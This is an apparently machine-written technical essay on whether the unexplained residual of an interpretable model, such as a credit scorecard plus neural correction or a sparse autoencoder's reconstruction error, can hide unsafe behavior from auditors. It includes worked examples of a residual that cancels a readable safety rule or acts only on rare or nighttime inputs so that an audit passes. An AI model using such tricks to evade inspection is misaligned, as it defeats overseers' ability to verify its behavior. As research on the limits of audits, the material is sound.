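# How Much Unsafe Behavior the Unexplained Residual of an Interpretable Model Can Hide

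## Background: a readable part, a leftover, and what hiding means

Interpretability research tries to make the workings of trained machine-learning models understandable to people. Almost no large model is understandable as a whole, so researchers often settle for a split: a part that people can read, plus a leftover that makes up the difference between that part and the full model. In symbols,

$$f(x) = g(x) + r(x),$$

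where $x$ is an input and $f(x)$ is the model's output. The interpretable part $g$ might be a linear formula, a set of named concepts or a sparse list of features. The residual $r$ is either a neural network of its own or the error of an approximation, and people cannot read it directly. If a reviewer inspects $g$, finds nothing wrong and approves $f$, then whatever $r$ contributes goes into use uninspected. That could include unsafe behavior, meaning any output that breaks a stated safety requirement, however rarely it occurs.

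Suppose a lender's scorecard starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 8 for each year in the current job (up to ten years), subtracts 40 for each recently missed payment and subtracts 200 for an open bankruptcy. The lender approves anyone who reaches 520. This card, which anyone can read, is $g$. The lender then trains a neural network on past loans to correct the card's mistakes and adds its output, $r$, to the total. An applicant with five years in the job and one missed payment gets 500 + 40 − 40 = 500 from the card. If the network adds 25, the total is 525, and the lender approves an applicant whom the card alone would have rejected.

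Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, built a real model of this kind. It predicts the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) as a linear formula plus a neural residual. Training includes a step called orthogonalization, which removes from the residual anything the linear formula could have expressed; without some such rule, many different splits give the same predictions. They fitted it to eight public credit datasets and asked how much work the residual did. Four of the eight, all without the optional fairness penalty, look like this:

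| Dataset | Default rate | Score variance from the readable part | Decisions the residual changed | Highest sign-error rate for any feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South German Credit | 30.0% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 22.1% | 52.7% | 8.4% | 47.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.7% | 39.9% | 3.4% | 21.5% |
| UK Credit | 4.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 42.9% |

For each feature, the researchers nudged its value in the direction that is riskier according to the readable coefficient. The last column shows how many applicants' full scores then went down instead of up.

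The residual is far larger relative to the whole score for Give Me Some Credit than for South German Credit, yet it changes about the same share of decisions in both. In UK Credit, the residual accounts for a quarter of the score variance but changes no decisions, probably because the cutoff is a 50% chance of default and only 4% of these applicants default, so hardly any scores come near it. With a stricter cutoff, the same model's residual might change some decisions. Even with no decisions changed, the readable coefficient for the worst feature in UK Credit has the wrong sign for 43% of applicants.

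### Two ways a residual arises

FINDR has a built-in residual. Its designers train $g$ and $r$ together and define $f$ as the sum of the two. They can log $r$ for every applicant, penalize its size during training, or switch it off.

A residual can also arise by subtraction. Researchers fit a readable $g$ to imitate a finished model $f$, and the residual is whatever $g$ misses, $r = f - g$. The finished model never computed $g$, and it has no component labeled $r$. Most work on large language models takes this approach, usually imitating something inside the model rather than its final output.

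What it imitates is the activation vector. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or word fragment) as a long list of numbers, and later layers work from that list. Single entries tend to mix many meanings. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to unmix them. In the primer that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, provide, an encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a list of features $z$, which can be longer than $h$ but is almost entirely zeros, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from those few active features. One common version trains the network to minimize

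$$\lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes using too many features too strongly. Another version simply keeps the $K$ largest features and zeroes the rest. People, or another language model, then look at the texts that switch a feature on and give it a name such as "Byzantine Empire". The name is a hypothesis about the number. In this setting $\hat h$ is the interpretable part and $h - \hat h$ is the residual.

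A concept model predicts through variables that its designers tie to human-named concepts. The standard kind, the concept bottleneck model, fixes its list of concepts before training, whereas an SAE learns its features first and people name them afterwards. A bottleneck model that grades knee X-rays might first score "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space", then compute the grade from those scores alone. A strict bottleneck like this has no residual, but designers who find it too inaccurate can add a side channel, $r$, that bypasses the concepts. Even without a side channel, the exact value of the bone-spur score might encode something about the patient's age. Researchers call it leakage when a concept variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

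The usual measure of how much an SAE misses is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and one means no better than guessing the average every time. "Variance explained" is one minus this number.

It is easy to read too much into a good score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But nearly all the variance in that model lies along one dominant direction, which an SAE can rebuild almost exactly. Writing $w_1$ for that direction's share,

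$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_1 + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs left 33.0% unexplained across all the other directions combined. Those directions make up about 1/890 of the total, so their unexplained part is about 0.04% of the total.

The score is also a poor guide to how the error affects the model's output. In experiments on Pythia-1.4B, *ReSAE* (2026) replaced the activation vectors at several layers at once with reconstructions, and the autoencoders that explained less variance preserved the model's predictions better.

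### Three senses of hiding

Suppose the lender has a safety requirement: never lend to anyone with an open bankruptcy. The card alone respects it, since a bankrupt applicant can reach at most 500 + 80 − 200 = 380. Someone who worries that the residual hides violations could mean any of these:

- Information: the value of $r$ makes it possible to predict when a violation will happen.
- Cause: $r$ brings the violation about, and changing $r$ would prevent it.
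- Rare inputs: $r$ is small on average but large on a few inputs.

People slide between these quite easily, and evidence for or against one often leaves the others open.

The residual $r$ can carry information about violations without causing them. For example, one branch of the lender leaves the bankruptcy field blank, so the card skips the 200-point deduction and some bankrupt applicants get loans. The network has learned to recognize that branch's applicants and subtracts 5 points from each. An auditor who sees $r = -5$ can therefore predict violations better than chance, but deleting $r$ would prevent none of them, because the card would still receive a blank bankruptcy field.

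The reverse case is a residual of +150 for every applicant. Bankrupt applicants with long job records now reach 530 and get loans. Since $r$ never varies, no classifier trained on it can pick out the violations, but setting it to zero stops all of them.

A variable can help predict a model's output without influencing it. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin (2018) objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this does not follow. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS well even if COMPAS never uses it. Similarly, if a classifier can detect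 a dangerous topic from the unexplained part of an activation vector, the residual contains that information, but the later layers may not use it.

For rare inputs, suppose the network adds 300 points for one applicant in a million and nothing for the rest. If scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, the FVU is about 0.004%. A bankrupt applicant with no missed payments who triggers the bonus scores at least 600 and gets a loan. Testing the removal of $r$ on ten thousand ordinary applicants would almost certainly show no effect. A large deviation need not be harmful either, since a rare −300 would only turn someone away. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states formally that the expected error over any distribution of inputs is at most the worst-case error. A guarantee on the worst case therefore covers the average, but the converse does not hold.

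Rare features may be especially likely to end up in an SAE's residual. Training minimizes average error, and a feature that almost never fires contributes almost nothing to the average. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on synthetic data with known features. When some features fired more often than others, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent ones. When all features were equally frequent, one popular design explained about 67% of the variance while recovering 3 of the 3,200 features.

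### Must an approximation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin's best-known argument is that a separate explanation $g$ of a black-box model $f$ cannot be completely faithful. If $g$ matched $f$ on every input, it would be a readable version of the model, and nobody would need $f$. So if $f$ is still needed, $g$ must differ from it on some input. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong has no good grounds to trust either the explanation or the model.

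One could object that a single function can have both an unreadable form and a readable one, as a compiled program and its source code do. Rudin's answer is that the original was then interpretable after all. Rao gives a more precise version using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If the shortest program for $g$ is shorter than the shortest program for $f$, the two functions differ on at least one input. This result is limited because it concerns the shortest possible program for $f$, which could be far smaller than a file of several billion weights, and no general method can compute that length. The theorem also doesn't identify the input on which the functions differ, which could be gibberish or an important request.

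Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the model's performance into the argument. Up to small terms, they prove

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \text{perplexity}] + \text{length of a fully faithful explanation} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)].$$

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the correct outputs, and $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces output $Y$ from input $X$. If the task is complex, the right side is large, and any faithful explanation of a model that performs well is too long for a person to take in. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts that matter for the application, and that regulators should assume explanations will stay incomplete.

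Rudin's remedy is to drop the black box and use a readable model alone. On structured data, this often loses little accuracy. A three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The FINDR results mostly fit this pattern. On six of the eight datasets, plain logistic regression did about as well as the model with a residual. On Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression did much worse, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) of 0.669 against 0.850. A better readable model, such as a rule list, might close some of that gap.

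Deleting the residual currently makes language models much worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment that inserted the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder (SAE) into GPT-4. The model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. In the comments on the post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one person suggested that if researchers ever understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception in it. Another doubted that the separation would be clean, because SAE reconstructions might "smuggle in lots of things" through the exact values of their features. Deleting the residual would not remove any leakage in $g$.

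The main reply to Rudin is that approximations can be useful even though they are wrong somewhere. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, compares them to simplified scientific models, which remain useful as long as users know where they are wrong. Oh calls this "bounded factivity" and admits to having no measurable criteria for the bounds. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point to practical benefits. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when it also highlighted the image regions behind its output. They acknowledge other studies in which explanations made people rely on the system too much. All of this is evidence about average accuracy, which is not enough to support a safety requirement that must never fail.

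So the reply depends on whether anyone can actually bound the gap. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, do it for SAEs and prediction loss. They replace the activation vector at one layer with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and prove that

$$R(M) \le R(\text{proxy}) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta.$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on new text, and $R(\text{proxy})$ is its average loss when it runs on reconstructions built from a fixed pool of features. The term $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average change in loss that reconstruction causes, $\eta$ is the chance that a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the widest range the loss can span. Researchers can estimate every term on the right from held-out text, with a margin for sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows.

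For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the resulting bound is lower than the loss of a predictor that guesses uniformly among all tokens. That is a weak baseline, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that testing the original model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss. Their certificate adds a measure of how much predictive ability the readable part preserves. But this measure is an average over text from the same distribution as the sample. A text that turns up once in a million draws could change the loss by the full $\Delta$ while adding only a millionth of $\Delta$ to $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$.

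## Why the split is not unique, and what orthogonalization fixes

For any function $h$,

$$g + r = (g + h) + (r - h).$$

The two sides give the same output on every input. Training data constrain only the total, so they can't determine which split training reaches. If $r$ is a flexible neural network, it can represent $r - h$ for almost any $h$, so training could end at either split whenever the readable part can also express $h$.

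Suppose the lender's network has learned to add 200 points for applicants with an open bankruptcy, which cancels the card's deduction. A reviewer who reads the card concludes that no bankrupt applicant can get a loan, although the full model ignores bankruptcy. Moving the 200 points from the network to the card leaves every applicant's score unchanged, but the card no longer deducts anything for bankruptcy, so the reviewer can see the problem.

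When a model adds a neural network to a linear formula on the same inputs, the split between them is not unique. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2021) points out that the network can learn linear functions as well as nonlinear ones, so any amount of the linear part can move between the network and the formula. *Orthogonal-by-construction augmentation of physics-based input-output models* (Györök, Schoukens and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. The true relationship is $y = \theta^* x$, the readable part is $\theta x$, and the network is a single linear layer $Wx$. Every pair with $\theta + W = \theta^*$ fits perfectly. If the true effect of a missed payment is −40, then $\theta = -40$, $W = 0$ is a solution, and so is $\theta = 60$, $W = -100$, where the readable formula rewards missed payments.

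The split is unique if the zero function is the only function that both parts can express. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) relies on a condition of this kind for networks that model how variables influence one another, and also requires the observed inputs to vary enough to distinguish the candidate functions. A general-purpose network fails the first condition because it is added to learn nearly any function, including those the interpretable part can express. Limiting how fast the network's output can change helps somewhat, but *LiD-GLM* (2026), which does this, still needs a separate orthogonalization step for full identifiability.

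### Projecting the network off the readable terms

Two functions $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal on a distribution of inputs if their product averages to zero, $\mathbb{E}[a(x)b(x)] = 0$. If a constant is among the readable terms, a residual that is orthogonal to all of them is also uncorrelated with all of them. (Neyman orthogonality, from semiparametric statistics, is a different idea: it is a property of estimating equations.)

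Rügamer, Kolb and Klein build this into the network. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per training example and one column per readable term, so the readable part contributes $Xw$. The network's last hidden layer produces another matrix, $U$, with one column per hidden unit, and a final set of weights turns it into the network's contribution $U\gamma$. Ordinary least squares supplies the matrix

$$P = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top,$$

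which turns any column of numbers into its best approximation by the readable terms. The "orthogonalization cell" subtracts that approximation from every hidden unit, so the model becomes

$$\eta = Xw + \tilde U\gamma, \qquad \tilde U = (I - P)\,U.$$

To prove identifiability, we multiply both sides by $P$. This leaves the readable part unchanged, because $PX = X$, and removes the network's part, because $P(I-P) = 0$. The result is $P\eta = Xw$, so the model's total predictions determine what the readable part contributes. If we moved a linear piece $\xi$ from the readable part to the network, the orthogonalization cell would remove it. If no column of $X$ is redundant, the coefficients $w$ are also unique.

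This helps the reviewer because the network can no longer cancel the card's bankruptcy deduction. An adjustment of "+200 for every bankrupt applicant" is a multiple of a card term, so the cell removes it. At least on average, a model can ignore bankruptcy only if its card visibly ignores it.

The guarantee covers only the readable part. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) excludes the network's own weights from its definition of identifiability, because many settings of those weights compute the same function. The 2021 architecture also has a gap, because it applies the cell only to networks that share inputs with the readable part and adds the output of any other network unchanged. For example, a network whose only inputs are photographs of an apartment would skip the cell, but a photograph can show how many beds there are, so the network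 could still carry part of the effect of a "number of beds" term.

Projecting during training also has practical drawbacks. With at least as many independent readable terms as examples, $P$ becomes the identity matrix and the cell removes the whole residual. Rügamer and colleagues consider this more a property of the method than a limitation, since unique readable effects are then possible only without the network. But networks usually train on small batches, and each batch gets its own $P$. With 40 readable terms and batches of 32, the cell removes the network's entire output throughout training, even if the full dataset has a million rows.

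At prediction time, batching also makes one applicant's score depend on who else is in the batch, because $P$ is computed from all of them. Rügamer shows that the extra error shrinks in proportion to one over the batch size, and that switching the cell off after training removes it, provided the network has learned features that are already orthogonal.

### Re-splitting a finished model

Rügamer's alternative is to train the model with no constraint and sort out the split afterwards. This is post-hoc orthogonalization. Regress the finished network's output on the readable terms,

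$$\delta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top U\gamma,$$

add $\delta$ to the readable coefficients, and subtract $X\delta$ from the network's output. In the example with coefficients $(+60, -100)$ for a missed payment, $\delta$ is −100. The readable coefficient becomes −40 and the network's becomes 0. Predictions stay exactly the same, because the procedure adds and subtracts the same quantity.

An auditor could do this to any finished model of the form $g + r$ without retraining it. The calculation needs one pass over the data, adding up $X^\top X$ and $X^\top U\gamma$ batch by batch, and gives the same answer as processing all the data at once. Rügamer applied it to a model of US flight delays, using roughly 120 million flight records. For most variables the readable curves barely moved. The exceptions were scheduled departure and arrival time, whose curves showed larger effects once the procedure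 had recovered the part that the network had captured. The original curves therefore understated how much the time of day mattered in that model.

There is a complication if the readable part has a penalty of its own. Smooth curves, for instance, usually come from a fit that penalizes wiggliness, with some penalty matrix $K$ and strength $\lambda$. Plain projection ignores the penalty and takes more out of the network than the penalized fit would have wanted. Rügamer calls this "over-orthogonalization" and corrects it by using

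$$\delta = (X^\top X + \lambda K)^{-1}X^\top U\gamma.$$

When the readable part is penalized, the residual's inner product with the readable terms is $\lambda K\delta$, which is generally not zero. So one can respect the penalty or have an orthogonal residual, but usually not both. Sparsity penalties make this conflict much more consequential.

### Choosing the smallest residual

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, start from a different principle. Their method, APHYNITY, combines a known but incomplete physical law with a neural network to predict how a system such as a pendulum moves. Many pairs of law and network reproduce the observed motion, including one in which the network does everything. APHYNITY picks the pair with the smallest residual:

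$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G},\, r} \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad g + r = f \text{ on the observed states},$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the family of physical laws and $f$ is the system's rate of change.

Since $r = f - g$, choosing the smallest residual means finding the member of $\mathcal{G}$ nearest to $f$. A smallest residual exists if every function has at least one nearest member in $\mathcal{G}$ ($\mathcal{G}$ is then called proximinal), and it is unique if every function has exactly one ($\mathcal{G}$ is then called a Chebyshev set). Under the usual mean-square distance, every closed convex set is a Chebyshev set. If $\mathcal{G}$ consists of all linear combinations of a fixed list of terms, the nearest member is the least-squares projection, and its residual is the only one orthogonal to every term.

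Under the very common definition of readable as "at most $K$ terms", though, the set of readable formulas isn't convex, and the nearest one may not be unique. For example, let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be orthogonal terms of size 1, let $f = \phi_1 + \phi_2$, and suppose a readable formula can use only one term. Then $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are equally near to $f$, and each leaves the other as a residual of size 1, so the minimal-norm principle doesn't determine which to use. If $\phi_2$ represents something dangerous, whether a reviewer sees it in the formula depends on how the tie is broken.

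Even a unique split can get the physics wrong. Yin and colleagues consider a damped pendulum with acceleration $-2\theta - 2\dot\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle and $\dot\theta$ its rate of change. The physical law includes only the pull toward the center, $-a\theta$, so the residual is $(a-2)\theta - 2\dot\theta$. They minimize its size and obtain $a = 2$, the true pull, which leaves the friction to the network. This is right if $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$ are uncorrelated over the states being averaged. But APHYNITY's experiments average over the training trajectories, and along the trajectory in this example, $\theta = e^{-t}\cos t$, the two are correlated. Averaging over that whole trajectory gives $a = -2/3$, so the "physical" part would describe a push away from the center. (The law requires a positive $a$, so in practice the estimate would fall toward zero.) The physical term absorbs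 some of the friction because friction is partly correlated with position along this trajectory.

### When unique coefficients are also true ones

Györök and colleagues, who work in system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of machines and processes from measurements, state the condition that the pendulum violates. Their design subtracts the network's projection onto the readable terms from the network, much as the orthogonalization cell does, but it stores the subtracted coefficients as fixed numbers after training, so a new prediction doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. *Orthogonal Projection-Based Regularization for Efficient Model Augmentation* (Györök, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that only encouraged orthogonality through a penalty, so engineers had to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

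Suppose the real system is $\phi(x)\theta^* + \Delta(x)$, where $\Delta$ is everything the readable terms leave out. If the trained model reproduces the system exactly on the data, the error in the readable coefficients is

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top\Delta,$$

with $\Phi$ holding the readable terms evaluated on the data. The error is zero if the true leftover happens to be orthogonal to the readable terms. Otherwise the method returns a unique, wrong answer.

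A small shift in the mean of the inputs can make the fitted coefficients wrong. In their test system, the output is $0.01 + u - 0.5u^2 + 0.1u^3$, and the readable part contains only $u$ and $u^3$. If the inputs $u$ are symmetric around zero, the missing terms are orthogonal to the readable ones and the fitted coefficients are correct. In one version, the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a mean of −0.01 instead of 0, a shift of one thirtieth of a standard deviation. According to the error formula, the cubic coefficient then converges to about 0.156 instead of 0.1, so more data doesn't help.

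"Identifiable" means only that everyone who analyzes the same function on the same data gets the same readable part. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) applies orthogonalization to language models, splitting the direction that represents a concept in one setting into a piece parallel to a direction shared across settings and a piece perpendicular to it. This split is unique for any nonzero shared direction, even a badly chosen one, so its uniqueness is not evidence that the shared direction is right.

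### A sparsity penalty can push readable structure into the residual

All these methods fix the list of readable terms and leave their coefficients unrestricted. Many interpretable models instead start from a long list and use a sparsity penalty to keep the formula short. This is usually an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Richter and Kilbertus (2026) prove in *OrthoReg* that such a penalty can break the link between a small residual and an orthogonal one.

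Their counterexample uses the same $f = \phi_1 + \phi_2$ as above. Both terms are on the readable list, so a perfect readable formula exists and the residual has no work to do. Training minimizes

$$\lVert f - w_1\phi_1 - w_2\phi_2 - r\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\lVert r\rVert^2 + \mu(|w_1| + |w_2|).$$

Take $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$. For any fixed coefficients, the best residual is whatever the formula misses, divided by $1 + \lambda_2 = 2$. Substituting that back leaves a separate problem for each coefficient,

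$$\min_w\; \tfrac12(1-w)^2 + 0.5\,w,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $w = 0.5$. The formula misses 0.5 of each term. The residual takes half of that, 0.25, and the other 0.25 stays unfitted. This solution costs 0.75 in total, while the perfect formula with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and no residual costs 1.

Starting from the perfect formula, moving a small amount into the residual always lowers the total penalty, because the L1 penalty falls in proportion to the amount moved, while the squared penalty rises only with its square. Raising $\lambda_2$ shrinks the residual's share, $\mu/(2\lambda_2)$, but never to zero.

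Fitting in stages has the same problem. If the sparse formula is fitted first and an unrestricted network then learns what the formula missed, the network learns only readable structure. The table shows how much of each term ends up in each place. Post-hoc orthogonalization in the table means re-splitting the model from the row above.

| Procedure | Readable formula | Residual | Unfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
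| Joint training, no L1 penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint training, $\mu = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| …then post-hoc orthogonalization | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sparse formula first, then a free network | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| …then post-hoc orthogonalization | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse formula first, then a network with an overlap penalty of 9 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

The last row shows the staged form of the remedy that Richter and Kilbertus propose. It penalizes the network for the squared inner product between its output and each readable term. Increasing the penalty weight drives the overlap toward zero but doesn't restore the missing amount to the formula, so the shrinkage shows up as error.

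Whether the penalty works also depends on the inputs at which it evaluates the network. Some hybrid models feed the readable part's output into the network instead of running the two side by side. Richter and Kilbertus construct a network of this kind that scores zero on the penalty, even though its contribution to the model overlaps with the readable terms exactly as much as before. This happens because the penalty evaluates the network at the original inputs rather than at the readable part's output.

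### What this suggests about sparse autoencoders

An SAE with an L1 penalty resembles the first stage of the staged procedure. If an activation vector were the sum of two perpendicular feature directions, each with strength 1, and the decoder already had both directions, a penalty of 0.5 would give each feature a strength of 0.75 and leave 0.25 of each in the residual. The "unexplained" residual would then contain weaker copies of features that people have already named.

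Because the split is not unique, the results of later experiments could be ambiguous. If a classifier detects requests for weapons instructions from an SAE's residual, the residual could hold a concept the SAE missed. The SAE could also have a good weapons feature but systematically understate its strength, which would be much less worrying.

The theorem doesn't prove that real SAEs do this. It applies to a fixed list of terms, whereas an SAE learns its directions along with its encoder, and decoder directions that are free to grow could offset the shrinkage. Real feature directions also overlap. SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest features have no L1 penalty to cause shrinkage, but the tie from the single-term example can still occur, so either of two concepts could end up in the residual.

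Projection isn't an obvious remedy either. An SAE often has more feature directions than the activation vector has entries, and together those directions typically span the whole space. Projecting the residual off all of them would then leave nothing, just as the orthogonalization cell deletes the network when there are too many readable terms. The SAE leaves a residual because its reconstruction can use only a few directions at a time, and requiring orthogonality to every direction doesn't account for that limit.

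### An orthogonal residual can contain anything else

Let $x_2$ and $x_3$ be independent inputs, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the readable part be linear. Consider the residual

$$r = x_2x_3.$$

The residual $r = x_2x_3$ has mean zero, and its average product with $x_2$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_2^2x_3] = \mathbb{E}[x_3] = 0$. By symmetry, its average product with $x_3$ is also zero. It is therefore orthogonal to every linear term, and the projection methods above would leave it unchanged, even though the inputs determine it completely. If the model's output is unsafe exactly when $x_2 = x_3$, then $r = 1$ in exactly the unsafe cases, while every linear function of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is uncorrelated with whether the output is unsafe.

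Now let the distribution change. Keep $x_2$ as it was, but let $x_3$ equal +1 more or less often, and recompute the split each time:

| How often $x_3 = +1$ | Readable coefficient of $x_2$ | Variance left in the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 0% | −1 | 0 |

The function is $x_2x_3$ in every row. It equals $x_2$ where $x_3$ is always 1 and $-x_2$ where $x_3$ is always −1. Both are linear effects, so they belong on the card. Each of the four splits is correct for its own distribution.

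The third row should worry an auditor most. On that data the readable formula is $x_2$ and the residual is zero, so the model looks fully explained by any measure. But if $x_3$ is −1 for some inputs when the model is in use, the model does the opposite of what the formula predicts on those inputs. No method could have caught this from the audit data, because $x_2$ and $x_2x_3$ are the same function there. This can also happen without any deliberate change in the inputs, if the audit sample is small and $x_3 = -1$ is rare.

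Adding $x_2x_3$ to the list of readable terms would fix this example, but if the list stops at pairs, a product of three inputs can play the same role. Listing every possible product would make the formula unreadable, because 30 two-valued inputs have more than a billion of them.

Even on the original distribution, orthogonality strictly holds only for the sample the method used. Richter and Kilbertus show that if a function is chosen independently of the sample, and its product with a readable term never exceeds 1 in absolute value, then with 95% confidence the product's average over 10,000 inputs is within about 0.027 of its true average. A trained residual depends on its training data, so the bound doesn't apply to that data. An auditor can instead check the finished residual on 10,000 fresh inputs, but this only tests for linear overlap on one distribution.

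Medina-Olivares and colleagues, whose credit model uses the projection, write that orthogonality doesn't show that the readable part captures the relevant structure, that its coefficients would hold under a distribution shift, or that the residual is small. Orthogonality does make their variance percentages meaningful, because the variances of two uncorrelated parts add up to the variance of the whole. On a different population the parts may be correlated again, and the percentages need not add up to 100%.

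Rügamer shows that when there are more examples than readable terms, a network with the orthogonalization cell can represent exactly the same total functions as one without it, so every unsafe model that was possible before is still possible. Orthogonalization determines how much of the output is attributed to each part of the model on one distribution, but it doesn't restrict what the model does.

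A small change to the bankruptcy trick in the lender's network shows this. The network now adds back the 200 points only for applications that arrive at night. Half of applications do, independently of everything on the card. Orthogonalization moves the average effect to the card, so the bankruptcy deduction drops from 200 points to 100, and the residual for bankrupt applicants becomes +100 at night and −100 by day. The card passes inspection because it gives a bankrupt applicant at most 500 + 80 − 100 = 480 points, and a loan requires 520. At night, the residual raises that maximum to 580, so the applicant gets the loan.

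## What semiparametric theory promises about a nuisance component

Orthogonalization makes a readable coefficient unique, but it can't show that the coefficient is true. For one closely related split, statisticians can. They want a single number, such as the effect of one missed payment on an applicant's credit score, and they have no formula for how everything else affects the score. So they write

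$$Y = \theta D + \eta(X) + U.$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $D$ is the variable of interest (the number of missed payments), $X$ is everything else on record, and $U$ is noise that has mean zero for every combination of $D$ and $X$. The unknown function $\eta$ can have any shape. This is the partially linear model, and it fits the pattern $f = g + r$, with $\theta D$ as the readable part and $\eta$ as the residual.

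Statisticians call $\eta$ a nuisance component because they have to allow for it but don't want to study it. A semiparametric model combines a few numbers of interest, here $\theta$, with an unrestricted function, here $\eta$. Semiparametric theory gives a strong guarantee about $\theta$ even when a machine-learning model estimates $\eta$ rather badly. But the guarantee doesn't extend to $\eta$ itself, and it depends on a condition that most interpretable AI models violate.

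### Removing the nuisance without knowing it

Robinson (1988), in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*, eliminates $\eta$ with a subtraction. Averaging both sides of the model over all applicants who share the same $X$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \theta\,\mathbb{E}[D \mid X] + \eta(X),$$

and subtracting this from the original equation leaves

$$Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \theta\,\bigl(D - \mathbb{E}[D \mid X]\bigr) + U.$$

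The nuisance component has dropped out, and $D$ now enters only through $V$, the part of it that $X$ can't predict. The method, known as partialling out, estimates the two conditional averages with flexible regressions, subtracts them, and fits a line through the origin to what is left.

Suppose a lender has two branches, $X$ records only the branch, and there are four equally common kinds of applicant. Each missed payment subtracts 40 points, and branch B adds 200 points to everyone.

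| Branch | Missed payments | Points | Surprise in payments | Surprise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 | +40 |
| A | 2 | −80 | +1 | −40 |
| B | 2 | 120 | −1 | +40 |
| B | 4 | 40 | +1 | −40 |

A line fitted to points against missed payments has a slope of +10, because applicants at the generous branch have missed more payments. A line fitted to the surprises has the correct slope, −40.

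Orthogonalizing the residual against missed payments would produce the +10. That procedure assigns any overlap between the two parts to the readable part, whereas partialling out uses only the variation in $D$ that doesn't overlap with $X$. Both answers are unique, but only −40 is the effect of a missed payment when the branch stays the same.

### Errors in the nuisance enter as a product

In practice, nobody knows the conditional averages, and machine-learning estimates of them contain errors. How much those errors matter depends on the equation that defines the estimate of $\theta$. A naive approach is to learn $\eta$, subtract it from $Y$, and regress the rest on $D$, which amounts to solving

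$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \eta(X) - \theta D)\,D\bigr] = 0.$$

If the learned function is $\eta + t\Delta$ instead of $\eta$, the left side changes by $-t\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X)D]$. This change is usually not zero when $D$ and $X$ are related, so the error in the learned function directly causes an error in $\theta$.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, build on equations that don't have this problem. For partialling out, write $\ell(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ and $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[D \mid X]$. The equation is

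$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\{Y - \ell(X) - \theta(D - m(X))\}\,(D - m(X))\bigr] = 0.$$

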